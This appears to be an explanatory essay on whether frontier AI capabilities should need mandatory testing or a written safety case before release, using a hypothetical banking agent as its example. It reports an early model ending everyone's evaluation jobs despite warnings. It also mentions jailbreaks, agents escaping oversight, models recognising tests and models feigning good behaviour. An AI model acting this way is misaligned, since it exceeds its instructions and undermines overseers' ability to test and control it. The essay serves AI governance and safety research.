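# Releasing untested frontier AI capabilities: required testing or a duty to justify

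## What has to be decided before an untested capability is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often release new capabilities before anyone has fully examined the risks. People disagree over what a developer should have to do first. Some want a testing gate, a rule that forbids release until the developer has completed specified tests and, in the strict form, passed them. Others want a justification duty, which allows release without full testing if the developer gives reasons, open to review, why the risk is acceptable. Still others would rely mainly on companies and authorities to watch for harm after release and withdraw a product if necessary. These positions are closer than they sound, and how much they differ depends on details that their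 names leave out and on what people mean by "untested".

### Abilities that nobody planned

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of a frontier model in *Frontier AI Regulation*, as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the safeguards they proposed have to apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. As a first rough marker, they suggested a training compute threshold of about 10^26 operations, perhaps more than any model had needed by 2023. Laws often use training compute as a marker too. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, leave danger out of their definition and include general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks.

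Such a model acquires its abilities during training, without developers programming them one by one. Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of text, and then to be a useful assistant. Its overall error tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but a particular skill can improve quite suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Even if they aren't real, testing is difficult because a general-purpose model might be good at so many things that no one could test them all.

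Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a recent case. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skill at breaking into software came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests, reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Even if it doesn't plan for this, a company that trains a model to write excellent code can expect it to get better at attacking code, but it is much harder to predict by how much.

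Models also gain abilities after release without being changed. Users found that asking language models to reason step by step made them better at solving problems, and access to a calculator or a search engine improves them further. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. The capabilities that matter for risk therefore depend on the model, its tools and its setting, so a model that is harmless in a chat window could do harm once it has a bank password.

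### From internal use to the public

Release means making a model or a new ability available to people outside the developer. Internal use comes before release and is easy to underrate. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers give their most capable models sensitive work, such as generating training data and maintaining the company's own systems, with limited outside oversight. Earlier writers counted a model as internally deployed only if no outsider could use it. Charnock and colleagues drop that condition because a model already on sale may also be doing safety-critical work inside the company. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies make these internal decisions than about public launches.

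In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI added a stage of release to trusted partners, between internal use and public release. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for a 24-hour review and opened it to staff on 24 February. In April it gave the model to Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and dozens of other organisations for defensive security work. It decided against a general release, although its written policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains that it released a later model in two forms in June. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology, and gave a small number of partners Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted.

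That month, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners, with broad access to come later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). By 7 October, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 was rolling out to ChatGPT users worldwide. Some models stay internal for longer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary, thezvi (2026) noted that one unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

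A staged release gives access to larger and larger groups of users, and differs from a slow release because there is a check before each increase.

### What "untested" can mean

Sometimes a capability is untested because nobody, or hardly anyone, has examined it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview barely covered the long, unattended sessions that worried the company most. Its automated tests did not simulate these sessions well, and a day was too short to find rare behaviour. Anthropic found the most concerning behaviour only afterwards, while monitoring internal use. In one incident, a researcher asked an early version to end a single evaluation job, and the model ended everyone's similar jobs despite specific warnings to be careful.

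In other cases, only the developer has examined the capability. Its results may be sound, but outsiders cannot tell, and outside evaluators sometimes find problems the developer missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how an outside evaluator, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An independent verifier is an outside body that does this kind of work or examines a developer's safeguards and arguments.

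Even a good test may have been run on a different version from the one released. Expert attack tests and trials with human participants take a long time, so Anthropic ran those for biological risks on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview, with the safeguards removed. It then used quicker automated tests to argue that the final model had comparable abilities. That argument is reasonable, but versions can differ a lot. A month after launch, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on its two "cyber ranges", practice networks for simulated attacks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that it completed both, including one that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

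A developer may also test the right version and still not learn enough. Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Such doubt is becoming more common, partly because the best models now get close to full marks on many of the tests with clear scores. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has found that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

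Finally, the tests may leave out tools or safeguards that the released product will have. A model tested without its tools looks weaker than it will be. Leaving out the safeguards makes the product look more dangerous than ordinary users will find it, but shows what an attacker could get by bypassing them. Results from tests with and without these features cannot substitute for each other. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for some purposes and Fable 5 for others, and stated which it had used.

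### An invented agent

We can compare the rules using a hypothetical case. A developer has built an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) that can work unattended for days in a user's email and bank accounts. It has completed 30,000 test runs without a serious failure, such as making a large payment the user didn't want. No run lasted longer than a day, and nobody outside the developer has tested the agent. The developer plans to release it to 200 million users on the same day and expects each to use it five times a day, or one billion uses a day in total.

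ChatGPT's agents can already make purchases for users through a feature called Wallet (Bonk, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026). Four of the largest US banks, however, let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

The hypothetical agent is untested in at least two senses. Nobody has examined runs longer than a day, and only the developer has examined shorter ones. A reviewer would also want to know whether the 30,000 runs used the final version and whether the bank connections were live or simulated. Still, any sensible rule has to give some weight to the evidence from 30,000 clean runs.

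### Four settings

Neither a testing gate nor a justification duty is a complete rule until somebody has fixed four things.

| Setting | Strict testing gate | Justification duty |
|---|---|---|
| What must exist before release | Passing results on every specified test | Written reasons why the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) is acceptable |
| Who judges | Whoever certifies the results | Whoever reviews the reasons |
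| What happens if evidence is missing at the deadline | No release | Open: the rule has to say |
| Who answers for harm | The developer, unless the law treats a pass as a defence | The developer, as author of the reasons |

The two rules seem to differ most in the first setting. Under a gate, the developer might have to complete 1,000 week-long runs before releasing the invented agent. Under a justification duty, the developer could skip those runs and argue that they matter little, perhaps because the agent stops and asks the user before making any payment above 50 dollars. Developers usually present such an argument as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues note that in some safety-critical industries the developer must also show that it could not reasonably have reduced the risk further, which goes well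 beyond showing that the risk is small.

Neither required testing nor a duty to justify determines by itself who judges whether a capability can be released. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under current company frameworks, the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and then decides that its own safeguards suffice. Required testing can have the same flaw. Anthropic's 24-hour review was a small testing requirement because staff could not use Mythos Preview in their coding tools until the results were in, but the company's own research leadership decided whether to allow that use. A duty to justify is weaker still if nobody can reject the reasons given.

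Too little attention goes to what happens if a regulator reaches its deadline without making a decision. Suppose it has 60 days to examine the invented agent, and on the last day it is still waiting for evidence about long runs. If the law treats silence as consent, the agent can be released without that evidence, and the review offers little protection. If silence counts as refusal, an understaffed office can hold up a harmless product indefinitely.

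On responsibility for harm, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that the organisation releasing a model on the basis of a safety case write the case itself, since it takes responsibility for the release. It should also state which changes to the model or its use would invalidate the case. Allowing the invented agent to run for longer would be an obvious example. Required testing creates a different risk, because a developer that has passed every test may argue after an accident that it did everything the law required.

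### Who loses when the evidence runs out

A law can easily combine required testing with a duty to justify. It could require fixed tests for the few dangers that people know how to measure, and written reasons for everything else. It could also vary the rule by stage, so that the developer of the hypothetical agent might need only good reasons to try it on 5,000 volunteers, but a set of week-long runs and an outside examination before the public launch. Either rule can also end up working like the other. Required testing works much like a duty to justify if the regulator may waive any test for a good enough reason, and a reviewer who rejects every argument that lacks week-long runs is in effect requiring them.

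The sharpest remaining difference is who bears the burden of proof, and so who loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours safety cases because they move the burden from finding failures afterwards to proving safety beforehand. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a legal reason for putting the burden on developers. It draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* litigation brought by New Zealand, which reasoned that the party threatening irreversible damage may hold most of the information about the threat. That seems right for AI, where the developer has the model, the test results and the incident logs. But the paper also concludes that regulators should authorise no AI product until its potential adverse effects are "fully understood", and if nobody can test everything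 a general-purpose model might do, no frontier model would qualify. The rule therefore also has to specify how much proof is enough, whoever bears the burden.

Anthropic has resolved doubt about whether a model passed a weapons threshold in different ways. In April it could not say with confidence whether Mythos Preview passed its threshold for known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards anyway. In June it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold for novel weapons, and it acted on that conclusion despite calling it a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models, though the public version did carry biology safeguards. Both decisions may have been sensible, but Anthropic made them under a policy it had written itself.

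The main uncertainty about the invented agent is how it behaves on week-long runs, which nobody has tried. If a strict gate requires those runs, the developer may not release the agent, even if it is in fact safe, and 200 million people wait for something useful. Under a justification duty where the reviewer must prove the developer's reasons wrong, users bear the risk, because the reviewer has no evidence from week-long runs either. If the developer must instead persuade the reviewer, the outcome depends on how good its argument is and how hard the reviewer is to convince.

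## The case for requiring tests before release

Supporters of a testing gate think that a release should wait when the evidence is missing. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public and should do the same for the most powerful AI models. A model that failed the review would stay unreleased. (Cars are the weakest of these comparisons, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.)

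Government testing is voluntary for American developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Sexton objects that developers can withdraw from this arrangement at any time, and that the government already controls releases but does it badly. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. It did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. On this view, required testing would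 put rules around the White House's existing power to stop a release.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the Senate. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for mandatory independent evaluation before developers deploy a model internally or externally. They cited incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight and broke into other organisations' systems. They did not say that developers must withhold a model that fails, although an enforceable standard would need a consequence like that, or at least a heavy fine.

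OpenAI's position is less clear. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress on the company's behalf for mandatory national rules, with common testing and independent assessment. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reported that the request included evaluation gates before deployment. But the only gate Lehane describes is one of OpenAI's own, which its Astra model had to pass before wider use inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release but let the developer decide whether to release them.

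According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive wants models to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do, and wants a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is more tentative. It presents the power to block or withdraw models as one of several options and suggests that governments could begin with something lighter.

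Academics had sketched such a system earlier. Belfield (2024) called it "release gate regulation" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies would first share their own test results, outside bodies would later run the tests, and regulators could eventually use the results to decide whether to authorise deployment.

### Four claims behind a gate

These proposals rest on four claims: developers gain from speed while others bear much of the harm; some harm cannot be undone; tests find dangers that argument alone would miss; and a rule that binds everyone removes the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Each claim has some merit, but they don't all support the same kind of rule.

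A developer gains customers by releasing early, but an attack carried out with its model may harm people who never bought anything from it. Developers do suffer from lawsuits and lost trust, and they sometimes hold back by choice, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. However, the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what any company can pay, so even a fully liable developer has too little reason to be careful. This argument seems right to most people who have thought about dangerous industries, but it is a reason for someone other than the developer to decide. A reviewer who reads arguments could do that as well as one who runs tests.

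The claim about irreversible harm supports required testing before release more directly. Anthropic limits its framework to risks that it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) makes the same point about liability, arguing that damages paid after a biological attack do not undo it. Sexton concedes that AI's catastrophic effects are still theoretical, though its hacking abilities are not.

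Undoing a release is different from undoing the harm it causes. The government could suspend Fable 5 because people use it through a service that Anthropic controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to require strict tests for a few extreme dangers and before weights are published, but a much weaker reason to hold back a hosted chatbot because it might give bad tax advice.

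Tests can reveal dangers that a written argument leaves out because nobody thought of them. The Fable 5 jailbreak is mixed evidence for testing. Somebody found it by attacking the model, which reasoning alone could not have replaced, but earlier safety evaluations had missed it. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Testing is worth requiring for the dangers it finds, even if a pass proves rather little.

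The last argument is that a common rule would remove a developer's fear of losing customers to competitors if it alone delays a release for testing. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, few enough for one federal rule to cover. The rule would have to treat them alike, because approving releases sooner for the president's friends would put the other developers at a new disadvantage.

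Foreign developers are the larger problem. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June, and no American testing requirement could have stopped it. Belfield expects governments to worry that others will undercut their standards, and proposes an international agency backed by an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries without certified rules. Until a similar system exists, a national testing requirement removes the disadvantage of delaying a release only among developers that the country's courts can reach.

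### From trigger to retest

A law requiring tests before release must first define which models it covers. Most proposals use the amount of computing power used in training. Belfield took the common threshold of 10^26 operations and expected it to rise over time. Anthropic's threshold is 10^25, but it applies only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These financial conditions exempt small companies. Anthropic also warns that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, in which case the law might have to use a threshold based on capabilities.

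The evaluator then needs access. Under Anthropic's plan, an outside evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk reports, and could expect reasonable answers to its questions. Belfield thinks the tests might also require access to the model weights. Some tests need a version of the model without safeguards, which would be dangerous if stolen, so Anthropic's plan would require evaluators to secure it in proportion to the damage a theft could do.

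Requiring tests means deciding which dangers to test for. Anthropic lists biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI adds chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) instead propose testing how much an agent acts on its own account. They break this down into how rigidly it holds its preferences, how far it can proceed without a human, and how stubbornly it pursues a goal. Evaluators would then check whether the agent stays controllable and within set limits under attack, much as regulators use crash tests for cars and stress tests for banks. Boddy and Joseph suggest measuring these tendencies by reading the model's internal activity, but this method has not yet been shown to work.

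The proposals are vaguest about what a model must do to pass. Sexton would ask whether a model is safe to release, Belfield whether it is acceptably safe with its safeguards in place, and Anthropic whether it poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. An examiner could not fail a model on those words alone. A usable standard would have to be more specific. In a hypothetical example, a model would fail if expert attackers, working against its safeguards, got it to produce a functioning attack on hospital software in more than 1 of 200 attempts.

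A decision about release can include options besides approval or refusal. The regulator Belfield proposes could ask for further tests, stronger safeguards or more training. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first, and would make every decision temporary and as reversible as possible.

A developer also needs to know how long a decision will take and how to challenge it. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court to block a model, with emergency measures that lapse after a set period unless a judge upholds them. Developers would get a fast appeal. Anthropic also suggests that the agency could be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding of significant risk by the developer or the evaluator, and not on its own view of the danger. That would guard against political abuse,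 but it would also prevent the agency from acting on its own concerns if the evaluator had underestimated the risk.

Finally, developers keep changing their models after release. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but does not propose any. Anthropic's rule for when a developer must publish a new system card could be a starting point. It applies when a model is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than any model the developer has deployed, or when a similarly capable model has materially weaker safeguards.

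### If the evaluator cannot block a release

Khan mainly objects that the compulsory evaluation in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. CAISI would examine the model and recommend changes, but the developer could release it anyway as long as it published the findings and its response. Khan describes this as, in practice, a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement. Khan thinks publicity beforehand and liability afterwards could work for most purposes, but both would come too late for a biological attack or a loss of control.

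This is a duty to justify that includes a compulsory test, and nobody can reject the developer's reasons. Sexton finds a similar gap in the main federal bills, which don't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

The deadline makes matters worse because OpenAI would let a developer release without penalty if CAISI ran out of time for lack of staff or computers. If five developers submitted models in the same month and CAISI had staff to test only two, the other three would be released unexamined. A developer could make this more likely by submitting at a busy time and answering questions slowly. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. That would help if the law specified what happens when the extension runs out. Otherwise, the same problem would return a month later. The law should also pause the deadline while the evaluator is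 waiting for the developer.

An advantage of OpenAI's design is that it keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and the public. Khan accepts that aim as legitimate, and after the Fable 5 directive, political interference is a plausible concern. But a law could let the agency block releases for only a few irreversible dangers, require it to defend each decision in court within weeks, and let all other releases go ahead at the deadline. This would give up some protection against lesser harms but keep the power to stop releases that pose those irreversible dangers.

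### Who would run the tests

A common objection to requiring tests before release is that the government lacks the people and money to enforce such a requirement. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported in July. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, split over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of an enlarged CAISI at $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

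If five developers each submitted four models a year for testing before release, CAISI's current funding would provide $750,000 per evaluation, even if it did nothing else. With $100 million, it would have $5 million for each.

CAISI has also published little. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, lists work from 2026 on three Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) and draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. Anyone can already download the weights of those three models, so evaluating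 them gives CAISI practice in testing but not in deciding whether a release should go ahead.

All this justifies building up the evaluator before requiring tests, but not giving up on the requirement, because there are few developers and the sums are modest for a national government. Support for a bigger CAISI also crosses party lines. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls on Congress to authorise it and increase its funding. Experts may be harder to find than money. Khan expects that even at $100 million a year the main constraints would be industry salaries and the cost of secure computing for classified work, since running tests on a finished model is comparatively cheap. Waiting for the evaluator to be ready could also delay the requirement indefinitely. OpenAI would make evaluation compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity,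 and names no date.

Licensed private evaluators could do some of the testing. Sexton thinks they might be better insulated from the White House, but they would find it harder to get classified information, and evaluators paid by developers could become rubber stamps. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common fund, rating them on the rigour of their reasoning and assigning the best ones to developers at random. Khan asks why anyone would build a new private industry to examine about five companies when the government could do it directly.

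But more money would not by itself make a government evaluator independent. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI staff were already reporting informally to a White House office. If that office had a say over which models pass, a developer on bad terms with the president would have reason to distrust a refusal, and the public could reasonably doubt an approval given to one of the president's friends.

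### Keeping the tests current

Another objection is that fixed tests become less useful over time, because models improve until they all pass and developers can train on questions that have become public. School examiners deal with a similar problem by keeping the syllabus for years and writing new questions each summer. A law could likewise specify the dangers and the acceptable level of risk, and leave the evaluator to replace the tests. The evaluator could publish its methods and pass marks but keep the questions secret.

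Someone has to keep writing the test questions, and that work has started slowly. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for judging the chemistry risks of AI models. It was the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026).

Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is also always open to influence from the companies that know most about the technology. American administrative law guards against this by requiring agencies to consult the public and give reasons before they change binding rules, but that takes time. Khan would let the companies contribute their expertise, but a public body would have the final say over the testing methods and outsiders would check them. This is probably the best compromise available, though the tests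 will lag somewhat behind the newest models.

Some dangers have no accepted test. Khan points out that nobody has agreed how to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself, although both are central to OpenAI's proposal. A strict rule can't require developers to pass a test that doesn't exist, so for now they need to justify release in writing where these dangers are concerned.

### The invented agent at the gate

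The agent that handles users' email and bank accounts might never reach a gate of this kind. If the developer built it by giving an existing model bank connections and longer running times, there would be no new training run to cross a computing threshold. If evaluators did examine it using Anthropic's or OpenAI's list of dangers, they would look for help with weapons or hacking and for loss of control, not for an unwanted payment of $4,000. Khan notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out fraud and consumer harm, the dangers most of the agent's 200 million users would be worried about.

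Boddy and Joseph would start from the agent and the setting where it works. An evaluator following their approach might connect the final version to simulated bank accounts and run it for a week at a time while attackers send false invoices to its inbox. The length matters because, in earlier research that Boddy and Joseph cite, agents failed to behave consistently over long periods. If the pass mark were 1,000 week-long runs without a large unwanted payment, an agent that makes this mistake once in every 1,000 runs, on average, would still pass about 37% of the time. If the pass mark were 3,000 runs, the agent would pass about 5% of the time.

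The developer could do all 3,000 runs side by side, so testing would take a week and checking the results perhaps another month. That is a short delay before giving software control of 200 million people's money, so requiring the tests looks worthwhile here. Updates would be harder to handle, because a developer that changed the agent every two weeks would have a new version ready before the evaluator had finished with the old one. The law could require the full set of runs only when the agent gets a new underlying model, longer running times or more power over money, and accept a day of checks for everything else. Someone would still have to decide which updates count as small, and the developer would know far more about that than the evaluator.

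## The case for requiring a justification

A developer that updates its agent every two weeks knows what has changed long before any evaluator does, and supporters of a justification duty want to use that knowledge. Under their rule, a missing test weakens the developer's case for release, but the developer may be able to make up for it in another way.

### Risks without an agreed test

The best reason to accept an argument instead of a test result is that many risks have no agreed test. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, makes this case in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Experts can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Hadfield wants the government to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to examine the most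 powerful models and develop better ways to measure them. CAISI, together with other public bodies and outside experts, would decide how much risk is acceptable.

Hadfield compares this to a crash test. The verifiers would run tests, but as long as nobody knows how much testing is enough, they would also have to judge a developer's reasons for not testing further.

The lack of tests also weakens safety arguments. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK's AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. If nobody can measure whether a model would escape human control, its developer can't prove that it won't. But the developer can change the release so that less depends on the answer, perhaps by giving the model fewer permissions, and then explain why the change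 is enough. A fixed test doesn't take such changes into account.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with safety cases in terms of who has to work out which precautions are adequate. A regulator that writes rules has to identify good practice itself, although it has less information and fewer experts than the companies. Some of what developers know is also hard to pass on, even if the law makes them share it. With a safety case, the developer has to find adequate precautions and argue that they are adequate. This gives it a reason to invent better ones, whereas it gains nothing by doing more than a rule requires.

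Developers know the most about their models but also have the most to gain from a favourable answer, so a reviewer needs to see much of what the developer sees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to that of employees. This access would make a duty to justify much more credible, because a reviewer could check what the developer had left out.

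Older industries moved towards safety cases for similar reasons. According to Buhl and colleagues, regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport once mainly checked whether companies had followed product design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach gave companies little reason to think about the safety of the whole system. Some regulators must now approve a safety case before licensing a nuclear plant, an oil installation or a rail operator. Most practitioners believe the method works, though there is little empirical evidence either way.

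Reviewers can also change their methods without waiting for a new law. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, for this reason. Under the bill, licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are adequate. The bill does not list technical tests. King expects today's criteria to become misleading or irrelevant. Even the model might stop being the right thing to regulate, since customers adapt models and connect them to other software. If that happened, Congress could rewrite a few definitions and keep the system of verifiers.

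A law that names only the dangers and lets an agency choose the tests would be nearly as flexible as requiring a justification, except when a danger is new. The agency would then have no test to choose and no legal duty to look for one.

Supporters also think a good argument shows more than a report that testers found no problem. "Our testers found no way to make the agent steal" could describe two people working for an afternoon. To turn that into an argument for safety, the developer has to explain why its testers would have found a way if one existed. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for example, barely covered long unattended sessions. If Anthropic had needed to argue that a day was long enough to find rare behaviour in such sessions, it would have had to face that gap before it gave staff access to the model.

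In Buhl and colleagues' method, reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. The developer's argument has to be about outcomes, so a checklist of good practices or a set of test results is not enough.

Buhl and colleagues don't think arguments are always better than rules. Rules are usually short and public, and a regulator can apply them the same way to everyone. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and whether it passes depends on a reviewer's judgement. Companies can try to game either system, by looking for loopholes in a rule or by getting a poor argument past a tired reviewer. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit an industry where the technology changes quickly, the risks are high, and the few companies involved can afford the work. Frontier AI fits most of this description, although experts disagree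 about how high the risks are.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, which has to be precise enough that it could turn out to be false. "The model is safe" is too vague. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case in which the developer claims that its system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1% as a possible limit on the chance of a catastrophe during the whole period of a release, which is 10,000 times as high for a release lasting a year. The paper also counts billions of dollars in damage as a catastrophe and recommends lower limits for worse outcomes, but the gap still shows how much the safety standard depends on who sets it.

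The developer then describes the setting, including the model's version, tools and safeguards, who can use it, and for how long. Clymer and colleagues count the people who review suspicious activity as part of the system, so a company that dismissed half of these reviewers would no longer be running the system it had defended. The developer also has to justify its assumptions about the setting, for example, that nobody will steal the model's weights or that business customers will follow the terms of service.

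Clymer and colleagues would next have the developer break the claim of "no catastrophe" into sub-claims about specific outcomes, such as the weights leaving the company's servers. The developer then divides the system into parts, argues that no part is likely to cause any of these outcomes alone, and considers what the parts could do together. For example, an agent that writes invoices and an agent that pays them might each look harmless but cause harm together.

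Developers can draw the resulting argument as a chart, with each claim resting on the claims below it, and assign each one a probability. This is useful because an argument made of plausible steps can be weaker than it looks. If a top claim depends on five independent sub-claims all being true, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the top claim has only a 77% chance.

Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test results, a report from outside attackers or a forecast of how much tools will improve the model. The developer has to explain how it got the evidence and why that evidence supports the claim. For example, a high score on a chemistry exam doesn't by itself show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

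The developer should also state and answer the doubts a critic would raise. If it claims that a model is too weak to help with an attack, for example, a critic could reply that users will find better tools and prompts than the developer's testers did. Clymer and colleagues suggest the developer could answer that such improvements will be too small to matter, or that it will watch for them and reassess the model. They also propose that outsiders write a rival case that the system is dangerous.

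Some risk will remain, and the developer has to say how much and who would bear it. Otherwise the person who approves the release doesn't know what risk they are accepting.

Finally, a safety case needs conditions for reopening it. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the argument allows for a year of improvement in prompts and tools, and for further training using up to 10% of the original computing power. Once either allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new case. Clymer and colleagues add that auditors should keep checking after release and withdraw approval immediately if new evidence, such as a new jailbreak, undermines the argument.

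### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer might use into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm even with no restrictions on it. Experts first work out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. They then design simpler tasks that anyone following such a plan would have to be able to do, and train the model on them. If the model still fails at these tasks, it probably can't carry out the plan. The training matters because a model might fail only for lack of practice or a good prompt, and an attacker could supply both.

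Developers could once use this argument for almost every system, but it now applies to fewer and fewer. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, so Anthropic could hardly have argued that the model was unable to help with a cyberattack. The argument also fails for the hypothetical agent, because that product is designed to move money.

Control arguments rest on outside measures that stop a capable system from doing harm.

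A developer that makes a trustworthiness argument accepts that the system could do harm, but argues that it won't because it reliably behaves as intended. The evidence is good behaviour across a wide range of tests. This evidence has two main weaknesses. Real use may differ from the tests, for example because millions of users together try harder to break the safeguards than the testers did. Some inputs that cause terrible behaviour may also be so rare that they come up only after release.

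A model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to address this. The developer could show that the model isn't pretending, or use the model's internal activity to determine whether the model itself represents an action as harmful. In 2024 they thought both would probably need fundamental research advances. The problem has since become more pressing because models now often recognise tests.

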